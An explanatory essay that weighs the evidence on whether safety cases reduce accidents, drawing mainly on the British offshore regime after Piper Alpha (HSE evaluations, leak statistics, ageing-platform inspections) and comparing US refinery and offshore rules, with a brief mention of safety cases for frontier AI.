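# Evidence on Whether Safety Cases Prevent Accidents

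## What a safety case is and what would count as evidence that it works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The company that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and a regulator or another independent reviewer examines it. Britain has the longest experience with safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice there to the nuclear licensing law that followed a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted it after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways and armed forces followed during the 1990s. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to write similar arguments.

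Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, noted that conflicting definitions of "safety case" seemed to be widespread, and used the term only for an argument about why a system is safe. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" for the same form of argument about any critical property, such as security.

### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, argument, evidence and scope. The objectives state how safe the system has to be. The argument is the chain of claims linking the evidence to the objectives. The evidence includes test results, calculations and inspection records, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The writer has to show that the system is safe, and the reviewer treats it as unsafe until then. Good test results are therefore not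 sufficient without an argument for why they show that the system meets the objectives.

An imaginary gas platform shows how the parts fit together.

- **Top claim (the objective):** a leak in the compressor room will kill someone in the living quarters less than once in 100,000 years.
- **Sub-claim A:** the shutdown system stops a leak before the gas can explode. Evidence: monthly detector tests, measured closing times for the valves, and a calculation of how fast gas collects in the room.
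- **Sub-claim B:** if gas does explode, the blast wall protects the living quarters. Evidence: a full-scale test of the wall design and a survey of the wall as built.
- **Scope:** normal production, at or below a stated pressure.

The argument joining these claims is that a death requires both barriers to fail, and that both will very seldom fail at once. A good reviewer would challenge that step first. A crew might switch off the gas detectors and prop open the door in the blast wall during the same maintenance job, which would remove both barriers at once. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls such an objection a "defeater" and likens it to a hazard in a physical system. The operator can answer it by changing the plant, or by narrowing the scope of the safety case so that no gas flows during the work.

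No safety case is a proof, because nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program, as Rushby points out, and knowledge of the system's surroundings is always incomplete. The objective can still be very demanding. In the AI example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer must argue that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The evidence is mostly tests of whether the model has certain dangerous abilities, and the developer must write a new case once the model improves by more than a stated margin.

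### Rules, goals and the regulator's acceptance

Early safety laws gave specific instructions. When the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in 1862, it blocked the only shaft and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two outlets. Rushby uses this example to illustrate prescriptive regulation, in which the law states which equipment, tests or procedures a company must use. Such rules are easy to check, but they tend to address the previous accident, and a company can satisfy all of them without asking what else might go wrong.

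Goal-setting regulation specifies a result and lets the duty holder (the company or body legally responsible for controlling the risk) decide how to achieve it. A British government committee under Lord Robens recommended this approach in 1972, on the principle that those who create a risk should control it. As a result, according to Kelly (2003) in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, developers and operators had to present a reasoned argument for safety, where complying with a code had once been enough. Leveson objects that requiring a safety case is itself a prescription. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts this only in a "narrow, academic sense", since the duty holder still chooses the contents and the arguments, subject to the regulator's scrutiny.

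The usual British goal is a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which put the risk on one side of a scale and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, stresses that the scale is deliberately tilted. An ordinary cost-benefit test favours a safety measure when its benefit *B* exceeds its cost *C*. Under ALARP the duty holder must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, that is, unless

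*C* > *D* × *B*,

where *D* is a factor greater than one that can rise with the size of the original risk. If *D* were 5, a company would have to spend £3 million to remove a risk valued at £1 million. The guide's own examples are more extreme: £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is plainly too much, while £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is plainly due. Between such extremes, HSE concedes, there is no simple formula.

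In the great majority of cases, inspectors judge whether risks are ALARP by comparing the duty holder's measures with established good practice, so in operation a goal-setting system includes a good deal of codified practice. Because ALARP allows some risk to remain, HSE tells its staff to expect some harm even where a company has done everything the law requires. An accident at a site with an accepted safety case therefore does not by itself show that the system failed.

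A safety case regime gives the document legal force. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* describes permissioning regimes, in which certain dangerous work may start or continue only if the regulator agrees, for example by accepting a safety case. Under the offshore law now in force, the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the regulator can order the duty holder to revise its safety case, giving reasons. If the regulator rejects the revisions, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation where it thinks the measures against a major accident are insufficient. The duty holder must review the case thoroughly at least every five years, submit material changes for acceptance, and follow the procedures that the accepted case describes. Failure to follow those procedures is a criminal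 offence, subject to limited defences.

A company can also write a safety case without such a law, for its own board or its customers. Evidence about the offshore regime would then apply only partly, because nobody outside the company could stop the work.

### How a written argument could prevent an accident

A safety case is a document, so it can reduce accidents only by changing what people do. This could happen in four places.

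Someone writing a safety case may find a hazard in the process. Buhl and colleagues argue that putting an implicit argument into words exposes gaps in it, as with the propped-open door above. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought this was the main purpose of a safety case; Sujan and colleagues report his view that the case should first assure the operator itself and second meet the regulator's requirements. The benefit depends on who writes the case. A consultant who produces a standard document far from the plant will find fewer problems than the engineers who run it, and may have no authority to fix them.

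The regulator or an independent assessor may see a weakness that the company missed or preferred to leave alone, and withhold acceptance until the company fixes it. This requires reviewers with enough time and knowledge. Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors had poorly defined criteria for accepting a safety case, and warned that understaffed regulators would struggle to build expertise when every submission looks different.

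A safety case may lead operators to maintain controls they would otherwise neglect, but a commitment in it has little effect unless someone checks it. For example, a platform's safety case might state that the crew tests the gas detectors every month, and an inspector can then check the test log against that commitment.

Lastly, the regulator may refuse to approve an unsafe system. Refusals are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. If a regulator never refuses anything, it may be approving every case without proper scrutiny, or companies may know its standards well enough to drop bad proposals before submitting them.

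### How it could do harm

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue in *Safety Cases* that a safety case that achieves nothing has a negative net effect on safety, because the money spent writing it probably comes out of some other safety activity. They conclude that research should not start by assuming "no effect". Sujan and colleagues note that safety reports for British petrochemical sites often run to several hundred pages, and ask whether the effort sometimes draws attention away from the daily running of the plant. The MIT Energy Initiative's page on *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the extreme form as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that the system is safe and do little to make it so. The result is a paper safety case, written to satisfy a requirement and with little effect on the system's design or operation.

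The other danger is false confidence. A manager who trusts a bad argument may be worse off than one who has no argument and stays wary. False confidence can arise even when everyone works hard, because a person told to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. In principle, the remedy is to use the safety case to search for problems. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes a statement from the inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, that safety cases "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". Rushby recommends vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view, but worries that a one-off safety case gets far fewer critical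 readers than a published standard does.

### Better than which alternative?

Because every safety activity uses resources, Habli and colleagues ask whether a safety case regime is better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how, instead of asking only whether safety cases work. They add that nobody has properly answered whether most other safety activities work either, so it would be unfair to demand an answer only for safety cases.

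Whether safety cases appear to work depends on what they are compared with. Almost any regime looks good compared with having no safety law. Compared with a well-enforced code based on decades of accidents, a safety case needs to bring enough benefit to justify its extra cost. It might do so where the technology is new and no adequate code exists, as Buhl and colleagues argue for AI. They also note that specific rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise and easier to enforce consistently, while a weak safety case may pass a subjective review. Another alternative, often overlooked in the debate, is to keep the form of the law and spend the same money on more inspectors or better equipment.

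The effect of safety cases is hard to isolate in practice because a government that introduces them after a disaster often creates a new regulator, hires staff and orders new equipment in the same few years. A fall in accidents then reflects the combined effect of these changes. To credit the safety case, one has to establish what would have happened in the same industry with the other changes but no safety case.

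The kinds of evidence differ mainly in how well they establish that counterfactual and how directly they measure major accidents. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | What investigators compare or collect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | Accidents at sites chosen by lot to write safety cases, and at the other sites | Very hard to arrange, with too few major accidents to count |
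| Natural experiment | Similar sites on either side of a border, date or size limit that decides who must write one | The two groups may differ in other ways |
| Before-and-after series | Accident rates in one industry before and after the law changed | Everything else that changed in the same years |
| Precursor counts | Frequent warning events, such as gas leaks or signals passed at danger | Reporting habits shift, and the link to disasters may be loose |
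| Predicted risk | Calculated deaths per year, with and without the improvements | The company's own model produces the answer |
| Recorded design changes | Hazards found, and equipment altered, during writing or review | The effect on risk is unknown, and the change might have come anyway |
| Inquiry findings | A reconstruction of one accident and the safety case's part in it | Successes never get an inquiry |
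| Opinion surveys | What engineers, managers and regulators believe | Respondents cannot observe the counterfactual either |

This ranking is only a guide. Any of the stronger study designs could use precursors such as gas leaks as the outcome, and a natural experiment on leaks would be more informative than a before-and-after comparison of explosions. Predicted risk and design changes could reasonably swap places, since a calculated death rate is only an estimate of safety, while a new valve is an actual change to the equipment. Inquiries rank low as a measure of the overall effect, but they often give the best account of how a safety case went wrong.

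The top row is unlikely to fill up soon. Running two forms of safety assurance on one project would double an already large expense, and Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would approve it. They add that holding the surroundings constant could spoil the result, because the effect of a safety case depends on the system and organisation around it. Natural experiments look more promising. British onshore sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances must submit a safety report, the onshore counterpart of a safety case, so researchers could compare sites just above and just below that limit. Most of the existing evidence belongs in the lower rows. Sujan and colleagues concluded from six industries that companies and regulators had adopted safety cases on face validity, the sense that stating one's reasoning must be better than leaving it unstated.

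Britain's record of steam boiler explosions is a strong example of before-and-after evidence, but it also shows the limits of such evidence. There were 561 explosions in the ten years from 1866 and 317 in the ten years from 1886, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, according to an 1899 assessment that Rushby cites. These drops are too large to be plausibly explained by chance, and they came while working pressures were rising. But design and operation also improved over the period, and drilled rivet holes replaced punched ones, so the totals do not show how much of the improvement was due to the law and how much to engineering. Safety cases did not yet exist, so the example also shows how much older methods could achieve.

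### The arithmetic of rare accidents

Boiler explosions were common enough to count. The accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent usually are not. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and that disasters strike independently at a constant rate. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then

*P*(none) = e^(−*T*/20).

For 20 years this gives e^(−1), so an industry whose safety cases improved nothing would still have a 37% chance of going 20 years without an accident. The chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after 60 years without one (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05).

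If the regime had halved the rate, to one disaster in 40 years, the chance of 20 years without a disaster would be 61%. That is only about 1.6 times the chance under a regime that did nothing, so the quiet spell should move a sceptic's opinion very little. A single disaster is no more decisive as evidence against the regime, because even with the rate halved, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 39%.

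The timing of safety case laws also biases before-and-after comparisons. Sujan and colleagues found that British safety case laws closely followed well-known accidents, so the "before" period tends to end with a disaster. If disasters happen once every 20 years on average, the 20 years before such a law will contain an average of two, the one that prompted the law and one other. The next 20 years will contain an average of one, so disasters would appear to halve even if the law had changed nothing.

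How many accidents would be enough? Take two periods of equal length, one before the reform and one after. If nothing changed, each accident is equally likely to fall in either period. If the rate halved, two-thirds of them should fall in the earlier one. The total number *n* needed to tell a share of two-thirds from a share of one-half, with an 80% chance of detecting a real halving and a 5% chance of a false alarm, is roughly

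*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.47) ÷ (0.667 − 0.5)]² ≈ 69,

where 0.5 and 0.47 are the standard deviations for a single accident under the two hypotheses. With a true halving, that means about 46 accidents before the reform and 23 after. At one disaster every 20 years, the first 46 would take 920 years.

This is why researchers study precursors. If an industry records 46 serious gas leaks a year, researchers could in principle detect a halving with one year of data from before the reform and one from after. This approach assumes that leaks and explosions fall together, which is false if companies merely report fewer leaks, or if they fix the common small leaks but not the rare large ones.

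Another way to reach 69 is to pool accidents from many industries or countries. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) relays Sujan and Habli's objection that the process of developing a safety case varies widely from one field to another. A pooled figure would combine safety cases that engineers used to redesign a plant with ones that nobody at the plant had read.

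## North Sea oil and gas platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 workers on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump after maintenance, and gas condensate leaked from a faulty flange. The vapour exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Until then the Department of Energy had regulated offshore safety through detailed rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that those rules led companies to aim for compliance and gave them little reason to study the particular risks of each platform.

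Lord Cullen published his inquiry report in November 1990. Two of its 106 recommendations changed how offshore safety was regulated: HSE should take over responsibility from the Department of Energy, and every installation should have a safety case accepted by HSE. The resulting Safety Case Regulations of 1992 took effect on 31 May 1993. Each operator had to show that it had an adequate safety management system (its standing procedures for finding, controlling and reviewing hazards) and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk of a major accident to a level as low as reasonably practicable. HSE had until 30 November 1995 to assess the cases for existing installations, after which no installation could lawfully operate without an accepted case.

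Safety cases were one part of a larger reform, so their effect is hard to isolate. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), by the head of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, already outlined further laws, and new regulations on fire and explosion followed in 1995.

The Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, did not want to wait until 1997 or 1998 for an evaluation, so HSE agreed to complete a full one in 1996 and a preliminary one before that. The preliminary evaluation, HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), brings together five studies, three by researchers at Aberdeen University and two by HSE staff.

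### What companies and workers reported

In early 1995 the Aberdeen researchers interviewed 78 managers at 21 companies with duties under the Regulations and at four contractors. Most approved of safety cases. They valued the changes in management and awareness more than the changes to equipment, and many complained about paperwork. Nine of the 21 companies said the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Seven of these had developed a system in response, and two had altered an existing one. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. That report had recommended the Regulations, so the two answers overlap, but they suggest that many companies began to change before the law required it.

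The researchers acknowledged that interviews were not enough for a full evaluation, which would also have to examine company documents and changes in working practice. They had no time for either. Three smaller companies did not take part because their managers were too busy, so the survey probably missed some of the firms most burdened by the paperwork.

The researchers asked the same 21 companies what they had spent. They estimated from the replies that complying with the Regulations would cost the industry £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, about half of its extra safety spending since Piper Alpha. Nineteen companies reported £971 million for 1992 to 1995, of which £780 million paid for physical work on the platforms and £134.5 million for preparing safety cases. The largest named items were temporary refuges, where a crew can shelter from fire and smoke (£202 million), and moving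 or separating the living quarters (£120.5 million).

These figures suggest that the first offshore safety cases were more than paperwork. They do not establish that the safety cases caused the building work, because many companies told the researchers they could not cleanly separate this spending from spending on other work after the disaster or on ordinary business. Reported savings up to 1995 were less than £20 million. HSE had expected a slow start, and had forecast benefits of £2.6 to £4.6 billion by 2006, mostly from fewer non-catastrophic accidents.

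For the workforce survey, the researchers handed out questionnaires to people waiting for flights to the platforms and got 1,102 back. The requirement for an accepted safety case made 72% of respondents more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks, and only eight people less confident. But workers would feel equally confident if the safety cases had falsely reassured them. Almost a quarter wrongly thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth wrongly thought HSE wrote it, so some of the 72% may have been expressing trust in the regulator.

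The workers' accounts of their own platforms are more informative. Of those who had spent at least a year on the same installation, 53% had noticed changes in how the company ran it since the start of 1993. About 70% of the changes they named had made them feel safer, and many of these were in areas the Regulations covered. Most of the changes that worried them were staff cuts and the heavier workload that followed.

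### What HSE's assessors changed

By the end of March 1995, HSE staff had sent operators 13 Level 1 notes, each raising an issue that the operator had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case, and 575 Level 2 notes, raising issues that might prevent acceptance. Operators had resolved 545 of the 588. In a limited sample that HSE analysed, about 10% of notes led to a tangible improvement in equipment or management, 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and 45% ended when the operator supplied more information. If the sample was typical, the 588 notes produced about 60 tangible improvements and more than 500 changes or additions to documents.

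HSE listed some of the larger changes, which cost between £10,000 and £8 million each:

- The operator of a floating production platform replaced six mooring lines after assessors raised the possibility that the whole mooring system would fail.
- The owner of a drilling rig fitted more powered valves and a back-up battery so that the crew could drain flooded pump rooms.
- Another rig owner agreed to add heat protection along the route from the temporary refuge to the lifeboats.
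- One rig owner could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit itself to upgrading. It withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in British waters.

The withdrawn rig shows how a count of refusals can mislead. By the November 1995 deadline, HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, though many operators first had to commit to major improvements. The withdrawn rig may have gone to work in another country, in which case the regime only moved the risk.

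HSE also argued that operators made repairs before submitting a safety case because they knew assessors would examine it, and that this hidden effect might be larger than the visible one. One manager said the Regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles". The argument is plausible, but nobody recorded which repairs operators made for that reason.

The list of changes is the evaluation's best evidence that the review of safety cases led to physical changes. But an inspector enforcing ordinary rules could have brought about some of them. For example, two of the listed rigs needed a new or modified gas separator because the old one did not meet existing British standards.

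### The predicted fall in deaths

The evaluation's most striking result is a predicted fall of about 70% in deaths on 13 installations. HSE chose these 13 because their safety cases gave each worker's risk of death before and after the planned improvements. To turn those risks into expected deaths, HSE multiplied them by the number of workers, counting two crews for each installation because one is always ashore:

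expected deaths per year = 2 × (people on board) × (risk of death per person per year).

Installation 9 is a steel production platform that started up in 1978, with 155 people on board. The operator put the initial risk at 3.9 in 1,000 a year, so the two crews of 155 had 310 × 0.0039 = 1.21 expected deaths a year. After the improvements the risk was to be 0.83 in 1,000, which gives 310 × 0.00083 = 0.26. The same calculation for the other installations produces these totals:

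| Installation | Expected deaths a year before the work | Expected deaths a year after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 9 (1978) | 1.21 | 0.26 | 79% |
| No. 13 (1978) | 0.94 | 0.22 | 76% |
| No. 2 (1970) | 0.92 | 0.23 | 75% |
| The other ten | 0.89 | 0.41 | 54% |
| All 13 | 3.96 | 1.12 | 72% |

HSE published totals of 4 and 1.19. It did not explain the small difference in the second figure, which hardly affects the percentage.

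This fall was a modelled estimate that nobody had yet observed when HSE published it. The operators' own staff and contractors produced the figures, and some of the work had still to be done. The models also differed from company to company. Brighton (1995), reviewing how HSE had assessed explosion risk in the safety cases, reported significant variation in the methods that operators and their consultants used.

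A rough check suggests that the starting figures were too high, or that these platforms were unusually dangerous. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce. If they were typical, four expected deaths a year among their crews would imply about 50 a year across the industry, equivalent to a disaster the size of Piper Alpha every three or four years. Britain had suffered one such disaster in nearly 30 years of offshore production. HSE's method may explain part of the gap. A footnote defines the risk as the risk to a person who is exposed continuously. If the operators calculated it that way, counting both crews doubles the number of expected deaths. The percentage fall would stay the same.

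HSE replied to such doubts by pointing out that many errors cancel out when one compares the same platform before and after. Errors that inflate both figures equally do cancel out, but a model that exaggerates how much a new fire wall helps will still overstate the improvement, and operators had some incentive to be optimistic about the "after" figure. HSE generally treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that a worker should have to bear. Seven of the 13 installations started above that level, and six of those seven finished below it. The table does not show whether the limit made operators do enough work to get under it, which is what a regulator would want, or encouraged them to choose assumptions that gave an acceptable answer.

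Even if the predictions were accurate, the fall in risk was, according to HSE, unlikely to be due to the Safety Case Regulations alone. HSE calculated that 82% of the fall came from the three old platforms in the table, whose operators were already making large modifications, partly for commercial reasons and to exploit the fields further. *Oil & Gas Journal* later reported an estimate that the regime had already reduced average individual risk by about 70%, but did not mention HSE's caveat.

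The evidence from Installation 4 is more favourable to safety cases. The platform began production in 1993, so its designers had probably started work after Piper Alpha and could learn from it. The operator still found improvements that cut the predicted risk by 60%. This is only one platform, but if safety cases merely prompted overdue repairs, they would have least to add on a newly designed one.

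### What companies had fixed before the Regulations

Companies did much of the engineering work before safety cases became compulsory. The 19 companies in the cost survey spent £878 million on extra safety measures between 1988 and 1992, nearly half of their total up to 1995. Of this, £465 million went on emergency shutdown valves, which stop the oil and gas in a platform's pipelines from feeding a fire. Companies also fitted isolation valves on the seabed, better fire and gas detection, and fire protection.

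Spending on the shutdown valves peaked in 1990, the year of the Cullen report, because 1989 regulations specifically required them. A prescriptive rule therefore led to the largest single safety purchase after Piper Alpha. The hazard and its remedy were already known, so the government did not need to ask each operator for a safety argument.

The work done before 1993 cannot all be treated as independent of safety cases, though. The inquiry had discussed safety cases in public, and HSE thought that companies had done some of the early work in anticipation of them. The valves also do not explain the predicted 70% fall. The "before" figures described each platform before the work planned in its safety case, so they should already have included valves fitted by 1992.

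### Three decades of leaks

The more important test is how often oil and gas leaked afterwards. Piper Alpha began with such a leak, and operators report leaks (officially "hydrocarbon releases") often enough for researchers to count them. HSE classes each one as minor, significant or major, using definitions it agreed with the industry, according to OEUK's *Quarterly HCR 2026 Q1* (2026). OEUK, the offshore industry's trade body, republishes the official figures. The table combines significant and major leaks.

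| Period | Significant and major leaks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 2012, yearly average | about 110 | Acheampong and colleagues |
| 2008/09 | 61 | HSE figures |
| 2009/10 | 85 | HSE figures |
| 2010/11 | 73 | HSE figures |
| 2023 | 21 | OEUK |
| 2024 | 27 | OEUK |
| 2025 | 19 | OEUK |

The three middle rows come from Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks*, and the 2023 figure comes from OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025). OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) shows no major leaks in the latest two years. In the late 1990s the industry had about 19 major leaks a year, according to Acheampong and colleagues.

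A fall this large probably reflects a real improvement, but how much safety improved is uncertain. British oil and gas production declined after peaking in 1999, so there was less oil and gas to leak. Classifying leaks by severity also requires judgement. HSE (2025) told a meeting with industry and unions that some significant gas releases in 2024 had been downgraded because of where they occurred or how likely they were to escalate. Counts of all leaks are even harder to compare over time, because European rules later made some minor leaks reportable. These newly reportable leaks account for 30 of the 92 leaks in 2024.

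To find out whether leaks fell for reasons other than the changing mix of platforms, Acheampong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to leaks from 1995 to 2011. In simplified form it is

ln(leaks ÷ installations) = *a* + *b* × year + (effects of age, type, location and water depth).

Leaks per installation fell by an estimated 3.2% each year, or about 40% over the whole period. The paper attributes the decline to the commitment of companies and the regulator under the safety case regime.

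The model alone cannot support that conclusion. Every installation in it came under the same regime, so there is no comparison group. The data begin in 1995, after operators had submitted their first safety cases, so they would not show any sudden improvement in 1993 or 1994. When the researchers added the price of oil to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Prices rose over much of the period, so the model may be unable to separate the effect of time from the effect of more money for maintenance.

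The timing also fits poorly with the safety case explanation. When the researchers estimated each year separately, the leak rate from 1996 to 2004 stayed between 5% below and 8% above its 1995 level. It then fell to 42% below that level by 2008. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like a fault in the data. Before the Regulations, HSE's economists predicted that better management would improve safety by 5% to 10% a year for five years and by half as much for the next five. The total leak rate shows no sign of this in its first decade, although each yearly estimate has a wide margin of error.

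One defence of the safety case regime is that crews may have become better at reporting small leaks, which would hide a real improvement. Major leaks, the ones most likely to cause another Piper Alpha, fell steadily from the late 1990s. That is consistent with the regime having reduced the most dangerous leaks, but the counts would look the same if companies had improved for other reasons.

Deaths are a poorer guide to safety than leaks because there are so few. Failures of ageing equipment killed two workers in 2002, while Envirotech Online's *Threat to water quality from oil and gas leaks falls* reports no deaths in 2010/11. British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this many years without one is only weak evidence that safety cases prevent them.

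### Ageing platforms with accepted safety cases

The best evidence about what happened after acceptance comes from Key Programme 3, an HSE inspection campaign that ran from 2004 to 2007. Low oil prices during the 1990s had led companies to cut staff and maintenance, and the condition of platforms had declined. Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* gives this decline and the two deaths in 2002 as the main reasons for the programme. The workers who complained about staff cuts in the 1995 survey had noticed an early stage of this decline.

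Teams of three inspectors examined how each company maintained its safety-critical equipment. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* explains that they scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance. They visited about 40% of Britain's 250 or so platforms, and nearly 60% of the installations fell short on the physical state of the plant, according to Offshore Technology. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported that inspectors found maintenance backlogs of 26,000 hours. Occupational Health & Safety's *Three-Year Probe of UK Offshore Industry Finds Problems* (2007) reported that many senior managers made too little use of the information they had about the condition of their equipment.

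All of these platforms needed an accepted safety case to operate, so acceptance had not ensured that companies maintained the equipment their safety arguments depended on. A company may state in its safety case that a valve will close in an emergency, but that statement is no longer good evidence if nobody has serviced the valve for years. An HSE manager told *Offshore Technology* that he was concerned about the variation between companies and even within them. If two platforms with the same owner and under the same law can be in very different condition, local management must account for much of the difference.

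Key Programme 3 does not show that safety cases were useless. The platforms might have been in a worse state without them, and there were no British platforms without safety cases for comparison. The regime also required operators to identify their safety-critical equipment, which may have helped inspectors decide where to look.

By 2009 HSE's follow-up had found good progress in the condition of the plant, and the leak rate had fallen during the same few years. Meanwhile, new Regulations, in force from April 2006, had replaced the compulsory rewrite every three years with a single safety case for the life of the installation. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that this cut the number of submissions over a typical 25-year life from 16 to 6 and allowed inspectors to spend more time on site. Leaks fell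 while HSE read fewer documents and inspected more equipment. The timing fits an effect of inspection better than an effect of the first safety cases, but this evidence is only suggestive because high oil prices may also have contributed.

Poor maintenance also caused a leak on Shell's Brent Charlie platform in May 2017, when corroded pipework released 200 kg of gas and 1,550 kg of crude oil inside one of the platform's concrete legs. It was the largest leak reported to HSE that year. The ventilation fans meant to disperse the gas did not work properly because Shell had not maintained them suitably either. The leak did not ignite, and investigators estimated the chance of ignition at less than 1%. A court fined Shell £560,000, according to HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* (2025). At the 2025 meeting with HSE, the RMT union was still complaining that companies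 were not clearing their maintenance backlogs.

### The later reviews

HSE does not appear to have published the full evaluation it had promised for 1996, which was to update the costs, examine the effect on risk more completely and perhaps use accident statistics. The Aberdeen consultancy AUPEC later carried out a larger study for HSE, *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999). HSE's 2020 review refers to a 1999 review by Aberdeen University, presumably the same study, and adds that the Health and Safety Commission judged the requirements "fundamentally sound" in 2004. The 2020 review cites no estimate of accidents prevented.

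In 2003 another consultancy, Vectra, carried out a literature review for HSE on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of British safety case regimes. A review of perceptions can show where engineers and managers agree and which complaints recur across industries, but it can't supply the missing comparison between installations with and without safety cases. Even Wilkinson, who defends safety cases against Leveson's criticisms, accepts that there is no rigorous body of evidence on whether they work, and considers this inevitable.

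Under a related part of the regime, offshore operators must have independent experts verify their safety-critical equipment, a system that replaced an older certificate of fitness. One HSE-funded study tried to estimate what would have happened if the certificates had continued. The researchers found too little cost data for a meaningful comparison and could not separate the effect of verification from that of other changes, so they interviewed people instead.

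HSE's two 2020 reviews also rely mainly on opinion. For its review of the 2005 Regulations, HSE asked whether a safety case was the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore. Twenty of 21 respondents to the duty holder survey agreed, as did 12 of 14 worker safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. These groups have different interests, so their agreement makes the result somewhat more credible. But the sample was small, HSE recruited it largely through trade associations and other industry bodies, and most respondents had built their working practices around safety cases.

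The one duty holder who disagreed wrote that the whole safety management system controls the hazards, "and not just one safety case that few people read". HSE gave this little weight because no other response resembled it. But HSE could have checked whether people read the safety case by asking crews what theirs contained.

The other review dealt with *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which added European requirements after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in American waters. HSE recommended keeping the regulations, although it did not consider that they had raised the level of safety protection and thought it was too early to judge their full effect. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) summarised the evidence, which came from surveys, workshops and interviews.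 Moving 320 installations to the new rules cost about £43 million, or £134,000 each. Participants saw only "minimal improvements" on the 2005 version, and said that safety cases were still getting longer, which was making them harder to use.

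## The United States as a comparison: offshore drilling and refineries

The United States is the nearest thing to a comparison group for the British regime. Its offshore operators and refineries face similar hazards, and many belong to the same companies, but American law does not require a safety case.

### What American law requires instead

At the start of 2011, American offshore regulation still relied on government rules and inspections, supplemented by voluntary industry practices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* (2011). Companies needed permits to drill, but they did not have to persuade the regulator that they had found and controlled the risks of a major accident.

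*Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), a staff draft from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, describes the rules for refineries in detail and argues for safety cases. The Board, a federal agency, investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone. The main refinery rule is the Process Safety Management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 1992, after an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical complex in Texas killed 23 people. It requires companies to carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong in each process, and update it at least every five years.

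This analysis resembles the hazard study inside a safety case, but the legal requirements attached to it are much weaker. The company must "control" the hazards it finds, but the standard doesn't set how far it must reduce the risk, so there is no equivalent of ALARP. The company keeps the analysis, and OSHA usually sees it only after a serious accident or a complaint, or during a rare planned inspection. OSHA has no duty to judge whether the safeguards would work.

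The Board's staff illustrate the problem with the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005. All 15 people who died were in or around contractors' trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the unit that exploded. The standard required BP to review the placement of each trailer beforehand. For one trailer, the review team attached a drawing of the interior and measured the distance to a warehouse, but did not analyse the danger from the nearby units. BP placed eight other trailers without any review. OSHA issued hundreds of citations after the accident, but none for the poor quality of the review, because the standard only required BP to complete one.

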